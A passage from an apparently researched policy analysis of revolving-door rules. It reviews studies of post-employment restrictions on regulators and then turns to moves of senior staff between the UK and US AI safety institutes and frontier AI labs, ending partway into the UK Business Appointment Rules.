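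The contract half of that exception is absent from the 2025 paper, which tested presidential appointees alone. The 2025 paper also reversed a result from the draft, in which firms that had recently hired an official were slightly less likely to renegotiate their contracts and the government appeared to gain. The two versions used different samples and definitions, so neither change is necessarily a mistake. But findings that depend this much on such choices deserve less confidence than their large samples suggest.

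Averages over large samples can also hide the clearest cases of officials favoring future employers. Darleen Druyun, a senior Air Force official, went to prison for nine months after inflating the price of a $23.5 billion deal to lease aircraft from Boeing, her future employer. A few cases like hers among nearly 13,000 firms would barely change the average chance of winning a contract, however much each one cost.

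## What happens when post-employment rules change or start to bind

Most studies of the revolving door use officials' later jobs to infer what they had wanted. A change in the rules can provide better evidence. Restricting what officials may do after leaving makes a private job less valuable to those already in office, without changing their ability or tastes. If they then become stricter, the prospect of a private job had probably been making them lenient, and if they become more lenient, it had probably been making them work harder.

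The effect of a post-employment rule is hard to isolate by comparing officials' behavior before and after it. Governments often pass these rules after a scandal, which may itself make officials more careful, and over time a rule changes who applies and who stays. The evidence is most useful when a rule covers some officials but not their close colleagues, or when similar places adopt it at different times.

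### The federal salary threshold

*Closing the Revolving Door* (Kalmenovitz, Vij and Xiao, 2023) studies a US rule that applies to federal employees whose pay reaches a set threshold. Employees count as senior if their basic pay is at least 86.5 per cent of a benchmark on the pay scale for high-ranking appointees. The threshold was $172,400 in 2021. For a year after leaving, senior employees may not contact their old agency on anyone else's behalf to seek official action, and may not represent or advise foreign entities. A wilful violation can bring up to five years in prison.

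The ban covers only contact with the agency, so a senior SEC lawyer can join a defence firm immediately and advise colleagues on dealing with the SEC, but can't write to it or attend their meetings with it. Other restrictions apply to federal employees at any salary, including a permanent ban on contacting the agency about matters they personally worked on. Crossing the pay threshold therefore removes only part of a private job's value, mainly the part that comes from contacts.

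Employees who want to keep that part have a reason to stay just below the threshold. Kalmenovitz and colleagues looked for such employees in federal payroll records from 2004 to 2021. The researchers could follow about 2.85 million individuals over time. Their figure of 22 million employees counts each person once for every year of service.

Researchers counted the employees in each $1,000 pay band at each of 166 agencies. They then estimated how many people each band would have without the post-employment rule, allowing for the usual build-up of staff at the top of each pay grade. If the band just below the rule's pay threshold has more people than expected and the bands just above the threshold have fewer, some employees have probably held their pay down.

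Thirty-three agencies had a statistically significant cluster of this kind, including the SEC, the FDIC, the Internal Revenue Service and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks. The other 133, among them the Environmental Protection Agency and the Social Security Administration, had none. When the researchers repeated the test with a false threshold $20,000 lower, only two agencies showed a cluster, so chance is unlikely to explain many of the 33.

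The agencies with clusters had more freedom to write rules and bring lawsuits without approval from other parts of government. They attracted an average of $9.6 million in lobbying a year, compared with $6.6 million for the others, and the industries that lobbied them paid better. This fits the idea that outside jobs matter most where officials have power and industry salaries are high. But the Bureau of Economic Analysis, which compiles economic statistics, also had a clear cluster, so staff can value later access to an agency even when it has little power over firms.

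Pay scales also affect where clusters can appear. The standard federal scale, which covers 70 per cent of the sample, stops at least $23,000 below the threshold, so most federal employees never get close enough to have to choose. The results therefore mainly apply to executives and staff at agencies with their own scales, such as the SEC.

### Whether staff held their pay down deliberately

The SEC provides the best evidence that the clusters are deliberate. Its staff were exempt from the salary-based rule from late 2003 until April 2014, and a significant cluster appeared there only after the exemption ended. Clusters also grew at agencies that had to write new rules under the Dodd-Frank Act, the 2010 overhaul of financial regulation. This work probably made their staff more attractive to industry.

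Weak performance doesn't seem to explain this. Employees whose pay was at some point within $5,000 below the threshold received nearly 30 per cent more promotions than others with broadly similar pay, and their bonuses were 22 per cent higher. Their promotions and raises slowed as they approached the threshold, but their chance of a bonus did not change. Bonuses don't count towards the threshold, so someone trying to stay below it would have no reason to refuse one.

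These employees were also more likely to leave government, and those who left were more than twice as likely as the average leaver to become lobbyists. But only about 0.2 per cent of all leavers in that comparison became lobbyists. The ban presumably matters more to people such as lawyers, who may need to deal with their old agency without registering as lobbyists.

Kalmenovitz and colleagues report that 49 per cent of staff at the 33 agencies respond to the rule and accept a $6,400 pay cut, or 7.4 per cent of the average salary. The 49 per cent covers only employees whose pay would otherwise have been just above the threshold, and is the share of them missing from that pay range. It doesn't show that half the workforce is considering private jobs. Only 4.3 per cent of staff at these agencies were ever within $5,000 below the threshold. The $6,400 is the most that a responsive employee would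 typically give up, so many gave up less. It is under 4 per cent of the salary of someone at the 2021 threshold.

### How the study infers leniency

The clustering of salaries shows that officials value what they can do after leaving, but it doesn't show that they do favours to get a job. To test for leniency, Kalmenovitz and colleagues used records of 609 SEC enforcement lawyers whose pay was within $5,000 of the threshold at some point between 2010 and 2017. From 2014, the contact ban applied to lawyers just above the threshold but not to those just below it.

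Before the change, the two groups had similar enforcement records. Afterwards, the lawyers above the threshold brought more enforcement actions relative to those below it. They were also more likely to lead a case, to seek a freeze on a defendant's assets, to allege fraud, and to file cases that the defendant contested. Kalmenovitz and colleagues conclude that the lawyers became stricter because a private job was now worth less to them, as the quid pro quo hypothesis predicts.

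Lawyers could influence which group they were in, which complicates the comparison. The share below the threshold rose from 64 per cent before the change to 94 per cent afterwards. If lawyers who wanted to keep their access held their pay down, those who remained above the threshold were those who cared least about access, and they may have been stricter for other reasons. The researchers adjusted for each lawyer's office and experience, but not for this difference. The reported shares also imply that the group above the threshold provides only about 55 annual observations after the change, or roughly 14 lawyers a year.

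This result seems to conflict with deHaan and colleagues' finding that SEC lawyers who later joined specialist defence firms had been tougher than their peers. Both could be right, because a contact ban makes connections less valuable but leaves the value of expertise mostly intact. As in Che's model, lawyers who could no longer sell their connections would put more effort into their cases, even if the prospect of selling their expertise had already made them stricter.

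Kalmenovitz and colleagues also compared whole agencies. Those with salary clusters had 15 per cent fewer paperwork regulations than the others, or about nine fewer per agency, and firms spent 2.1 million fewer hours a month complying with them. This is much weaker evidence of leniency. An agency may need fewer forms because of what it regulates, and having fewer regulations does not mean that its officials treat firms better than the facts warrant. Kalmenovitz and colleagues cautioned in a July 2023 draft that whatever causes clustering at an agency might also reduce the burden of its rules.

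### Estimates for longer, shorter and stricter rules

The researchers then used a model to estimate the effects of rules that nobody has tried. In its simplest version, an employee is just willing to stay at the threshold when

share of pay given up = λθτ ÷ (r − μ)

where λ is the yearly rate at which outside offers arrive, θ is the value of a private job relative to a government one, τ is the share of private earnings lost to the restriction, r is the discount rate, and μ is the growth rate of pay. The payroll data give the left-hand side. The researchers took λ and μ from the data as well, set r at 10 per cent, and solved for θ.

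They also assumed that officials can raise θ by being lenient, and that the expected cost of leniency rises with its square. Finally, they assumed that a 10 per cent fall in the lifetime value of a government career reduces the supply of staff by about 2.5 per cent.

| Change in policy | Pay that staff would give up to avoid the restriction | Leniency | Supply of staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extend the restriction from one year to two | Almost doubles | Falls 0.5% | Falls 0.13% |
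| Abolish the restriction | Falls to zero | Rises 1.7% | Rises 0.18% |
| Double the cost of leniency to officials | Falls 50% | Falls 50.2% | Falls 4.1% |

In *Closing the Revolving Door Comes With Tradeoffs*, Kalmenovitz, Vij and Xiao (2023) describe the last policy as doubling the chance that lenient regulators are caught and reprimanded. They suggest that stronger internal oversight may achieve more than longer restrictions. They may be right, but their model is weak evidence for it.

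The 50 per cent fall follows almost entirely from the assumption about costs. If the cost rises with the square of leniency and the benefit rises roughly in proportion to leniency, doubling the cost halves the leniency an official chooses, regardless of the payroll data. If the researchers had assumed that the cost rises with the cube, the same policy would have reduced leniency by about 29 per cent.

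The model also sets θ equal to leniency, so a private job would be worth nothing to an official who was never lenient. This excludes the possibility that firms pay for expertise. The researchers say the model doesn't specify what officials do to improve their prospects, and that they call it leniency because of their findings on enforcement and paperwork. The estimates can't provide further support for the quid pro quo hypothesis because the model assumes it.

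The small effect of a longer restriction also results partly from an assumption. The model assumes that each year of restriction costs the official a year's private earnings. Someone who joins the government at 23, leaves after 15 years and retires at 65 has 27 working years left, so a one-year restriction costs less than 4 per cent of the value of the private career. This overstates the loss from a contact ban, which lets people earn a salary in the meantime. But the model also leaves out the risk that the job disappears while the official waits. Waiting periods work in Brezis and Weiss's model because of this risk, so a true waiting period could have a larger effect than the one in the table.

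The finding about avoidance is more robust because it relies on few of these assumptions. A harsher rule gives people more reason to keep their salaries just below the threshold where it applies. Governments could make avoidance harder by applying the restriction to particular duties regardless of pay.

The estimates also changed considerably during 2023. The April figures come from a summary of a conference talk, the Gupta Governance Institute's *Closing the Revolving Door* (2023).

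| Estimate | April 2023 | July 2023 | October 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agencies with a significant cluster | 13 | 35 | 33 |
| Share of staff who respond | About 32% | 31% | 49% |
| Pay given up | $4,000 | $11,000 | $6,400 |
| Regulations, compared with other agencies | 51% fewer | 51% fewer | 15% fewer |
| Rise in leniency if the restriction ended | Almost 3% | 1.3% | 1.7% |

In April, the researchers estimated that abolishing the restriction would save firms $340 million a year in compliance costs, while doubling it would cost them $240 million. By July, their estimate of the saving from abolition had risen to $457 million, even though the predicted increase in leniency had more than halved. These amounts come from superseded versions and indicate little more than the order of magnitude. Xiao lists the paper as forthcoming in the *Journal of Finance*, so the published estimates may differ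 again.

According to POGO's *SEC Finally Finalizes Revolving Door Rule*, the argument for exempting SEC staff from a one-year contact ban was that the ban made it hard to recruit talented people from industry. The agency's inspector general warned in 2011 that the exemption opened the door to "potential abuse". The SEC gave up the exemption in 2013, stating that it was "no longer experiencing undue hardship" in hiring. This suggests that an agency can still recruit under a one-year contact ban, though hiring from finance was probably easier in the years after the financial crisis.

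### State utility regulators

American states adopted revolving-door laws at different times, so researchers can compare states that had just passed one with states that had not. *What Do Revolving-Door Laws Do?* (Law and Long, 2012) makes this comparison for electricity prices between 1960 and 1996. State commissions set the prices that utilities can charge, so a commissioner who hopes to work for a utility might allow higher ones. The laws covered large parts of each state's public sector and almost never mentioned utility commissioners, so states probably did not pass them because of electricity prices.

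On average, the laws had no significant effect on residential, commercial or industrial prices. When Law and Long estimated the effect for each year separately, they found that industrial prices were 5 to 9 per cent lower in the first four years after a law and then returned to their earlier trend. They suggest that large industrial customers gained influence as utilities lost it, but that commissions eventually had to let utilities recover their costs. Utilities may also have found other ways to influence commissioners, such as campaign contributions.

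Even the temporary fall in industrial prices is uncertain. By the same measure, they were already about 4 per cent lower in the year before a law took effect, although that estimate was not statistically significant. Compared with that year, prices fell by less than 1 per cent in the law's first year and by about 5 per cent at most. Prices are also a crude test of leniency, because fuel costs and other factors limit how far a commissioner can move them.

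Law and Long also tracked 97 commissioners who left office between 1994 and 2005. The average commissioner served six and a half years, but those in states that barred them from later working on their old cases served about three years less than others. They were also 40 percentage points less likely to take a private-sector job. Such a large difference is surprising for a fairly narrow restriction and suggests that these states differed in other ways. A longer study of the same question, *Revolving door laws and state public utility commissioners* (Law and Long, 2011), found that commissioners in states with revolving-door laws also had less expertise.

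Law and Long think a ban on working on old cases may encourage commissioners to leave early, because each year in office adds to the cases they can't work on later. They also suggest that the laws make the job less attractive to ambitious people. If so, a law can reduce favours to industry and still make regulation worse. But the evidence compares different commissioners in different states, so it can't separate the effect of the laws from other reasons why some states attract less experienced regulators.

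Evidence from municipal bonds is more favourable to restrictions. *Revolving Door Laws and Political Selection* (Fisman, Leder-Luis and colleagues, 2026) describes research by Brancaccio and Kang on state reforms that limited the later jobs of officials who help issue these bonds. After the reforms, governments issued simpler bonds. This is consistent with a loss of influence among underwriters, the financial firms that sell the bonds to investors, because they may prefer complex designs. The restrictions may have had a clearer effect here because a bond's design, unlike an electricity price, is largely a choice.

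Some evidence also suggests that restrictions reduce the value of connections. Law and Long cite a study by Gely and Zardkoohi of firms with ties to new members of the US cabinet. These firms' shares earned unusually high returns when presidents Carter, Reagan and George H. W. Bush made the appointments, but lower returns under Clinton, whose administration had introduced tighter post-employment restrictions. Only one administration in the comparison had the tighter rules, so other differences between presidents could explain the lower returns.

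### Side effects in legislatures

There are many state legislators, and states have changed their post-employment rules often enough to show how a cooling-off rule affects recruitment and turnover. We can learn little from legislators about whether an inspector would favour a future employer, because legislators write laws and face elections.

Fisman and colleagues compared state legislatures from 1968 to 2022, using differences in when states adopted restrictions. By the end of 2025, 40 states had them, most commonly a cooling-off period before a former legislator may lobby. After a state adopted a law, the share of departing legislators who registered as lobbyists within a year fell by 3.9 percentage points, from 6.1 per cent, and the share who did so within two years fell by 5.4 points, from 9.4 per cent. The laws therefore worked as intended, at least while the cooling-off period lasted.

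They also made elections less competitive.

| Outcome | Average before or without a law | Change after a law |
|---|---|---|
| New candidates entering a race | 0.92 | 0.14 fewer |
| Incumbents who ran again | 78% | 3.7 points more |
| Incumbents who won | 73% | 4.4 points more |
| Candidates who stood unopposed | 31% | 9.4 points more |

The fall in new candidates was steepest among independents and moderates. Fisman and colleagues argue that people with strong ideological motives will run regardless of what job they can get afterwards, while others are more likely to weigh the loss of a lobbying career. They had also expected the laws to deter the most able candidates, but they used education to measure ability and found mixed results. Gamalerio and Trombetta found that restrictions on Italian local politicians raised the politicians' average level of education. The Italian rules mainly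 affected jobs in state-owned enterprises and the bureaucracy, which may attract politicians with few other options.

Incumbents stayed longer, whereas utility commissioners left sooner. One likely reason is that a time-limited lobbying ban delays the reward for leaving by the same amount however long people serve, while a ban on working on old cases covers more work each year they stay. The details of a rule may therefore determine whether an agency's experienced staff stay or leave sooner.

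It is less clear whether a longer cooling-off period would help. Fisman and colleagues cite Strickland (2020) as showing that interest groups hire fewer former legislators when the period is longer, but Kalmenovitz and colleagues cite the same study as finding no significant reduction.

Research on congressional staff shows how employers and employees can get around a rule that covers only some staff. Kalmenovitz and colleagues describe work by Cain and Drutman on a 2007 law that imposed a one-year ban on some former staff. Fewer of the staff it covered became lobbyists, but demand for staff it did not cover rose by a similar amount. The law may therefore have affected which former staff became lobbyists more than how many did.

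Elisa Wirsching's *Sorting for K Street* (2025) examined how the staff responded to a rule that applies from a certain level of pay. According to PoliSciData's summary, staff adjusted their employment choices to keep their access to well-paid lobbying work. Kalmenovitz and colleagues found the same kind of avoidance in federal agencies. Together the studies suggest that salary thresholds are a poor way to decide whom a restriction covers, because the employees who care most about the restriction have the most reason to stay below the threshold.

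### The one-year ban for senior bank examiners

US bank supervision has a stricter restriction that depends on duties rather than salary. For one year after leaving, a senior examiner may not take a paid job at a bank he or she was responsible for examining, even if the job would involve no contact with the regulator.

The ban targets the clearest conflict of interest. Its narrowness probably limits the harm to recruitment, because an examiner can still go straight to another bank, but it also limits the protection the ban offers. Tabakovic and Wollmann found that patent examiners favoured firms near their future employer as well as the employer itself. A bank examiner who had been similarly generous to several banks could join one that the ban did not cover.

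The results on the salary threshold can't show how well the examiner ban works. The FDIC and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency both had clusters, which suggests that some of their staff value later access to their old agency. But the examiner ban delays a move to one particular bank, which affects a different part of a job's value than a contact ban does. A direct test would need to compare the same official's ratings of banks that the ban covered and other banks, before and after it began. Few outside researchers could run that test, because the ratings are confidential.

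### The case for rules that differ by agency

The examiner ban was written for one kind of work. Eckstein and co-authors argue more generally that rules should vary by agency and sector, in the CLS Blue Sky Blog article on their count of former officials at S&P 500 companies. More than a third of those officials had started their company jobs within two years of leaving government. The gap was significantly shorter for people from Congress and the Federal Reserve than for people from the SEC, the Department of Energy or the Department of Justice. Eckstein and co-authors argue that judging the revolving door as simply good or bad overlooks such differences.

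The gaps by themselves don't show where restrictions should be tighter. A short gap means a recruit arrives with current knowledge and contacts, but it could also mean companies urgently need their skills. The sample includes only people who became directors or executive officers of very large companies, and these people may have little in common with a typical inspector or analyst.

The evidence on how officials respond to rules supports the proposal better. Only 33 of the 166 agencies that Kalmenovitz and colleagues examined had significant salary clusters, so the same contact ban seems to matter a lot to staff in some agencies and hardly at all in others. A contact ban also burdens a lobbyist more than an engineer.

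However, tailored rules give agencies more opportunity to ask for weak ones. The SEC's exemption was a tailored rule, and it lasted about ten years. Once the contact ban applied to SEC staff, they cared enough about it to hold down their own pay.

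## Who has moved between government AI institutes and frontier labs

The effect of a cooling-off rule at an AI institute would depend partly on where its staff come from and where they go. The public record covers only a handful of people, all senior. Most moved from a lab into government. Two have since taken positions with a lab, one as an employee and one on a nonprofit board.

| Person | Position at the institute | Earlier work at a lab | Later position |
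|---|---|---|---|
| Geoffrey Irving | Research director, then chief scientist, UK AISI | OpenAI, Google DeepMind | Starting a research nonprofit; still advises UK AISI |
| Jade Leung | Chief technology officer, UK AISI | OpenAI | Vice-chair of UK AISI; part-time fellow at Stanford |
| Paul Christiano | Head of AI safety, then senior adviser, CAISI | OpenAI | Board of the OpenAI Foundation, while still a government adviser |
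| Collin Burns | Chosen as director, CAISI | OpenAI, Anthropic | Removed within days |
| Elizabeth Kelly | Founding director, CAISI | None | Anthropic |

### From the labs into government

Irving led research teams at OpenAI and DeepMind before joining the British institute, as he explained in *Why I joined AISI*. He started in April 2024. In *Reflections on AISI* (2026), he recalls that within days officials asked him to check the technical details of the Seoul Commitments, a set of voluntary safety promises by AI companies. Google was one of the signatories.

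Irving, who had recently left DeepMind, helped word promises that its parent company was about to make. His background might have helped him spot loopholes that others would miss. It might also have led him to sincerely consider a weaker wording reasonable, which is the risk of an industry outlook. Nothing suggests that he weakened the text.

Leung led OpenAI's governance team before joining the institute. Others in the British leadership came from outside the labs. The AI Security Institute lists Adam Beaumont, formerly chief AI officer at the intelligence agency GCHQ, as interim director. UKTN (2024) reported that Chris Summerfield was joining from the University of Oxford.

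Christiano led research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems behave as people intend, at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021. He then founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit. In 2024 he became head of AI safety at the US institute, where his job was to design and conduct tests of frontier models, according to his official NIST biography, *Paul Christiano (Fed)*. He left Anthropic's oversight body when he joined the government, according to Financial News' *OpenAI Recruits Former U.S. AI Safety Official as Director* (2026).

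For people with careers like these, it is hard to separate the influence of an old job from the hope of a new one. Irving's account gives a small clue about the old job's influence. When he left DeepMind, he thought most of the safety research he cared about belonged inside the companies, which had better access to the most capable models. He now calls that "a bad take" and blames it partly on his "AI lab blinders". He also thinks habit and groupthink confine the labs' safety teams to a fairly narrow set of strategies.

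This recollection resembles Kubic and Toynbee's finding that SEC reviewers with industry ties became less lenient after several years in government. It comes from one person, and an institute's chief scientist has an obvious reason to speak well of work outside the labs. But it suggests that a recruit's outlook can change fairly quickly.

### The removal of Collin Burns

In April 2026, the Commerce Department chose Burns, who had worked at OpenAI and most recently at Anthropic, to direct CAISI. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) reported on 23 April that the department had picked Chris Fall instead. A Commerce official thanked Burns for his willingness to serve and said the department had decided to move in a different direction.

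Accounts differ on whether Burns had formally started. Mitchell wrote that the department selected Fall while Burns was still "in the onboarding process". Slashdot's *White House Pushed Out New AI Official After Just Four Days* (2026) cites unnamed Washington Post sources who said that Burns began work on a Monday and that the White House pushed him out that Thursday. One source said Burns was told that afternoon to resign. Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year* later described him as the centre's previous director.

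These accounts can both be true, because new employees often spend their first days on paperwork and briefings. An earlier version of Mitchell's story said that Burns would leave CAISI, which implies that he had started there. He probably had, but he can hardly have had time to make any decision that affected a lab.

The Commerce Department did not publicly give Burns's past employer as the reason for his removal. Two of the Post's sources said officials were concerned about his work at Anthropic, and one of them added that some senior people at the White House had not known about his selection in advance. MeriTalk, a trade publication, summarised the Post's account more bluntly, saying the White House removed Burns after realising he had worked for Anthropic.

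Anthropic was then in a public dispute with the administration. It had refused the Pentagon unrestricted use of its technology, and Pete Hegseth, who runs the Pentagon, had declared the company a risk to the military's supply chain. Officials may also have worried about a conflict of interest, since Burns would have overseen tests of his former employer's models. But that worry should have extended to OpenAI, where he had also worked, and the reports mention only Anthropic. The dispute therefore seems the more likely explanation, although Burns's ties to Anthropic were more recent.

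Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, wrote on social media that Burns had moved a long way for the job and parted with valuable shares in Anthropic. Ball called his removal "a dumb but predictable own goal". Reports of the post don't give the value of the shares or specify whether Burns sold them or forfeited ones he had not yet earned. If he sold them, he lost only any later gains, whereas he would have received nothing for forfeited shares.

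In either case, Burns had apparently removed the most direct financial conflict before starting, but he still lost the job. Other lab researchers may reasonably conclude that giving up their shares would not protect them if the administration came into conflict with their old employer. That could make it harder for CAISI to recruit the people who know most about frontier models.

Fall had no such ties. According to ExecutiveGov, he had held various government roles and spent three years as a vice-president at MITRE, a nonprofit that does research for the government. After he resigned in July, a Commerce official told Axios that the department had always intended his appointment to be temporary (*Scoop: Trump AI security agency head resigns*). But in April the department's spokesman had announced him as "the next Director", and the statement Mitchell quoted did not mention a short term.

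### From the institutes to the labs

Elizabeth Kelly is the clearest case of someone leaving an institute for a lab. She was the founding director of the US institute and led it when it signed testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024. She now heads beneficial deployments at Anthropic, according to Concordia's short biography, *Elizabeth Kelly*.

The agreement with Anthropic is poor evidence of a favour to a future employer. It gave the institute access to models, which the institute needed and had no power to demand. OpenAI also signed an agreement. To show leniency, a critic would need evidence that Kelly treated Anthropic better than OpenAI and that her colleagues did not do the same. Nobody appears to have produced such evidence, or to have alleged that she acted improperly in office.

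A more serious question is what she could offer Anthropic afterwards. Kelly had led an organisation that obtained early access to OpenAI's models, then joined OpenAI's main rival. She is a lawyer who had worked on economic policy in the White House and as an executive at Capital One's investing business, so technical details would probably have been less useful to her than to one of her testers. Her background also suggests that Anthropic hired her more for her knowledge of policy and management than for research. That knowledge could include personal contacts, but her job title doesn't suggest lobbying.

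Christiano's case is more unusual because he took a position with a lab without fully leaving the government. On 9 September 2026, the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI's business, appointed him to its board. He also joined the board committee that oversees safety and security across OpenAI.

Reports disagree about his board roles and whether he has left CAISI. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) reported that he was joining the boards of both the nonprofit and the company, and referred to his role at CAISI in the past tense. Financial News also reported that he had left CAISI, but said he still advised a government safety office in the Commerce Department. The OpenAI Foundation described him as a current senior adviser at CAISI and said he would be only a non-voting observer on the company's board. The Foundation's account of the board seats is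 probably the most reliable, since it made the appointment.

The Foundation also announced that Christiano would recuse himself, as a government adviser, from all matters related to OpenAI and from all model evaluations. There is good reason to include evaluations of other companies' models, because a harsh verdict on a model from Anthropic or Google could help OpenAI. Lourie's study of equity analysts found signs of such harshness towards a future employer's rivals.

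But the recusal also prevents CAISI from using Christiano for what he does best, because testing models was the centre of his work in government. The recusal cannot protect decisions he made before September from a possible conflict of interest. The announcement omits when he and OpenAI began to discuss the position, so an outsider cannot tell from it whether he should have stepped aside sooner.

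In 2024, Christiano gave up his place on Anthropic's oversight body to enter government. Two years later he joined OpenAI's oversight body while keeping a government role. An unusually strict committee member could do a great deal of good at OpenAI, which may well justify some inconvenience to CAISI. But the public now has to rely on recusal to manage the conflict of interest, whereas leaving Anthropic's body had removed it.

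Critics quoted by Financial News see the appointment as part of an effort by AI companies to influence regulation by recruiting officials. The Foundation replies that Christiano has been an independent voice on whether the industry's safeguards are adequate and will challenge prevailing assumptions. Christiano has said publicly that he owns no OpenAI shares and that he does not think the industry, including OpenAI, is on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level.

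Someone OpenAI had hired for his leniency would be unlikely to talk this way. His appointment fits the human capital hypothesis at least as well, since a safety committee can use someone known for rigour. However, he earned much of that reputation through research before he joined the government, so his appointment is weak evidence of whether labs reward strictness in office.

### Those who left for other work

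Irving announced in 2026 that he would leave UK AISI and return to the San Francisco Bay Area for family reasons. He planned to start an alignment research nonprofit and continue advising the institute. He urged experienced researchers to apply for his job.

Leung gave up her full-time posts as the institute's chief technology officer and the prime minister's AI adviser at the end of September 2026. The Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) attributed the change to personal circumstances. She became vice-chair of the institute and security adviser to the government's AI Taskforce, and took a part-time fellowship at Stanford University's Hoover Institution.

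Both had worked at OpenAI, and both could presumably have found well-paid jobs at a lab. This counts against the idea that people only work at an institute between two lab jobs. But either of them could still join a lab later, and a nonprofit may depend on labs for money, model access or future jobs for its staff. A study that ended in December 2026 would record that neither had gone to industry, much as the SEC study did for lawyers who had not yet left when its data ended.

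### Ministers and advisers in Britain

Several of the best-known moves involve people who created or advised the institutes but never tested a model there. Sunak, who founded the British institute as prime minister, now advises Anthropic and also has a role at Microsoft. Liam Booth-Smith, his former chief of staff, joined Anthropic too. Sunak still argues for government testing, and told The New York Times in May 2026 that companies "can't be left to mark their own homework."

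Matt Clifford's move to Anthropic caused the largest dispute. He had helped to set up the Frontier AI Taskforce, which became UK AISI, and to organise the Bletchley Park summit. He later wrote the government's AI Opportunities Action Plan. In early September 2026 he joined Anthropic as managing director of international affairs, dealing with governments outside North America. He planned to remain chair of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds high-risk science with public money.

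ARIA pays to use Anthropic's models, so its chair would have been working for one of its suppliers. According to The Next Web's *Matt Clifford quits as ARIA chair over his Anthropic job*, ARIA said that its parent department had reviewed the arrangement and agreed on safeguards, including that Clifford would recuse himself where a conflict could arise. Anthropic added that he took no part in ARIA's commercial discussions with the company and could not see them. ARIA's executives handled those discussions, with outside lawyers.

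Chi Onwurah, the Labour MP who chairs the Commons science and technology committee, called the arrangement a clear conflict of interest, and on 7 September, five days after it began, Clifford announced that he would step down. He said he did not want his new job to distract from ARIA's work, while The Guardian reported that pressure from senior MPs had forced him out. At the minister's request, he agreed to stay until 6 November while the government looked for a successor. The conflict was therefore to continue for two months, with safeguards much like the original ones.

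Onwurah welcomed the resignation but asked to see the department's assessments of the conflict. Those assessments mattered because the department had decided that recusal was enough, and without its reasoning outsiders could not tell whether it had been careless or Parliament had overreacted.

Other critics worried about what Clifford would bring to Anthropic. Tom Brake, who runs the campaign group Unlock Democracy, argued that someone who takes detailed knowledge of AI policy to a company can weaken the government's position when it later wants to be cautious. openDemocracy complained that British start-ups would have to compete for public contracts against someone who had the phone number of every senior politician and official who mattered.

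Those objections concern the use of contacts and inside knowledge after leaving office, and don't imply that Clifford favoured Anthropic while he worked for the government. The Next Web reported that there were no allegations or evidence that he had done anything improper.

Clifford's arrangement resembled the one Christiano entered the same week. Each man held a public role and a position with a lab at the same time, and relied on recusal. The British arrangement collapsed almost at once, perhaps because Clifford chaired a public body that was a customer of his employer, and because his new job was to deal with governments. Christiano, by contrast, is an adviser, and his new role is to oversee a lab's safety. But CAISI tests OpenAI's models, whereas ARIA only buys Anthropic's, so Christiano's overlap is closer to the work that the revolving door might distort.

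### White House officials

In the United States, the labs have also hired from the White House. *美国AI巨头打响华盛顿关系战* (2026), a report by the Chinese financial news service 财联社, counted at least two former Trump administration officials at Anthropic and three at OpenAI by October 2026. Chris Liddell, a deputy chief of staff in Trump's first term, joined Anthropic's board in February. In September, Sihao Huang, who had led the AI team at the White House science and technology office, became Anthropic's head of frontier compute strategy. Thomas Lind, who had worked on AI policy for the national cyber director, joined OpenAI's national security policy team.

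As far as the report shows, Huang and Lind never worked for CAISI, but they came from the offices run by Kratsios and Cairncross, whom Lutnick had reportedly invited to co-manage the centre in the spring. If the White House now has more say over what CAISI tests and publishes, the career plans of White House staff matter as well as those of CAISI's own staff. There is no public evidence that Huang or Lind influenced an evaluation.

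OpenAI also hired Ball, a main author of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan who had criticised the removal of Burns. The Next Web's *Ahead of its IPO, OpenAI hires Trump’s AI-policy architect* (2026) reported in June that he would lead a new policy team.

Michelle Nie Duncan, a researcher at the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, told Cailian Press (财联社) that the labs know the administration can affect their business in many ways, including through government purchasing and export controls. She thinks they learned the value of good relations with the White House from Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. She also said officials might want to move for a reason unrelated to favours, since people who hope to shape how AI is governed may have more influence inside a lab than in government.

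If she is right, higher government pay would not keep all of these people in office. A cooling-off rule might also deter some who cared more about policy than money, since they would have to spend a year or two with little influence in government or at a lab.

### Why the names are weak evidence

The Revolving Door Project, a campaign group, has counted 98 former senior officials of the Biden administration who joined companies in the AI industry, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Amazon. In *What the AI Industry Gains from Hiring Former Biden Officials* (2026), the group calls the revolving door a tool the industry uses to get lax regulation and lucrative contracts. It also acknowledges that some career officials might have stayed in government if the Trump administration had not pushed them out.

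A count of 98 shows that such moves are common enough to notice, but the likelihood of an official making one can't be calculated without the total number of senior staff. The 98 would be nearly 10 per cent of 1,000 staff and about 2.5 per cent of 4,000. Amazon and Meta also employ people in many businesses besides AI, so some of the 98 may have little to do with frontier models.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) says that its 100 or more technical staff have experience in industry, academic and nonprofit labs, but it does not say how many came from each. Neither institute appears to publish figures on where its leavers go, so here too the share who join labs is unknown. If 40 technical staff had left AISI since 2023, the public list of names could look the same whether four or 20 of them had joined labs, because newspapers seldom report where a junior researcher goes next.

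Those junior researchers may be the most important people to count, because they run the tests and decide which attack to try next and when to give up, while a director mostly sees the results. The named cases are therefore least informative about the staff with the most direct opportunity to be lenient.

Even a complete list of moves would not show what anyone did while in government. Tabakovic and Wollmann could detect favouritism by patent examiners because they had about a million decisions, each linked to an examiner and a law firm. An equivalent study of the institutes would need data on who tested each model, how long they spent on it, what they found and how the published summary differed from their notes. Outsiders don't even have summaries of CAISI's recent work on American models.

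## The rules that apply when AI institute staff leave

In Britain and the United States, a researcher who leaves an AI institute for a frontier lab can usually start the new job within weeks. The British government can impose a waiting period, but none appears in the decisions published by the department that used to run UK AISI. American law does not delay the job. Both countries rely more on limiting the researcher's contact with government afterwards. The European Union can forbid a job for up to two years.

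### Who has to ask permission in Britain

The Business Appointment Rules cover civil servants, including those at UK AISI. The government last updated its guidance, *Business Appointment Rules for Crown Servants*, in October 2025. The rules aim to avoid reasonable concern that the hope of a job influenced an official's decisions. They also aim to stop former officials from exploiting contacts or sensitive information, and to stop companies from gaining an improper advantage by hiring someone who knows their competitors' secrets.

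The rules depend on whether the person was in the senior civil service (SCS), which has three grades below permanent secretary, the official who runs a department.

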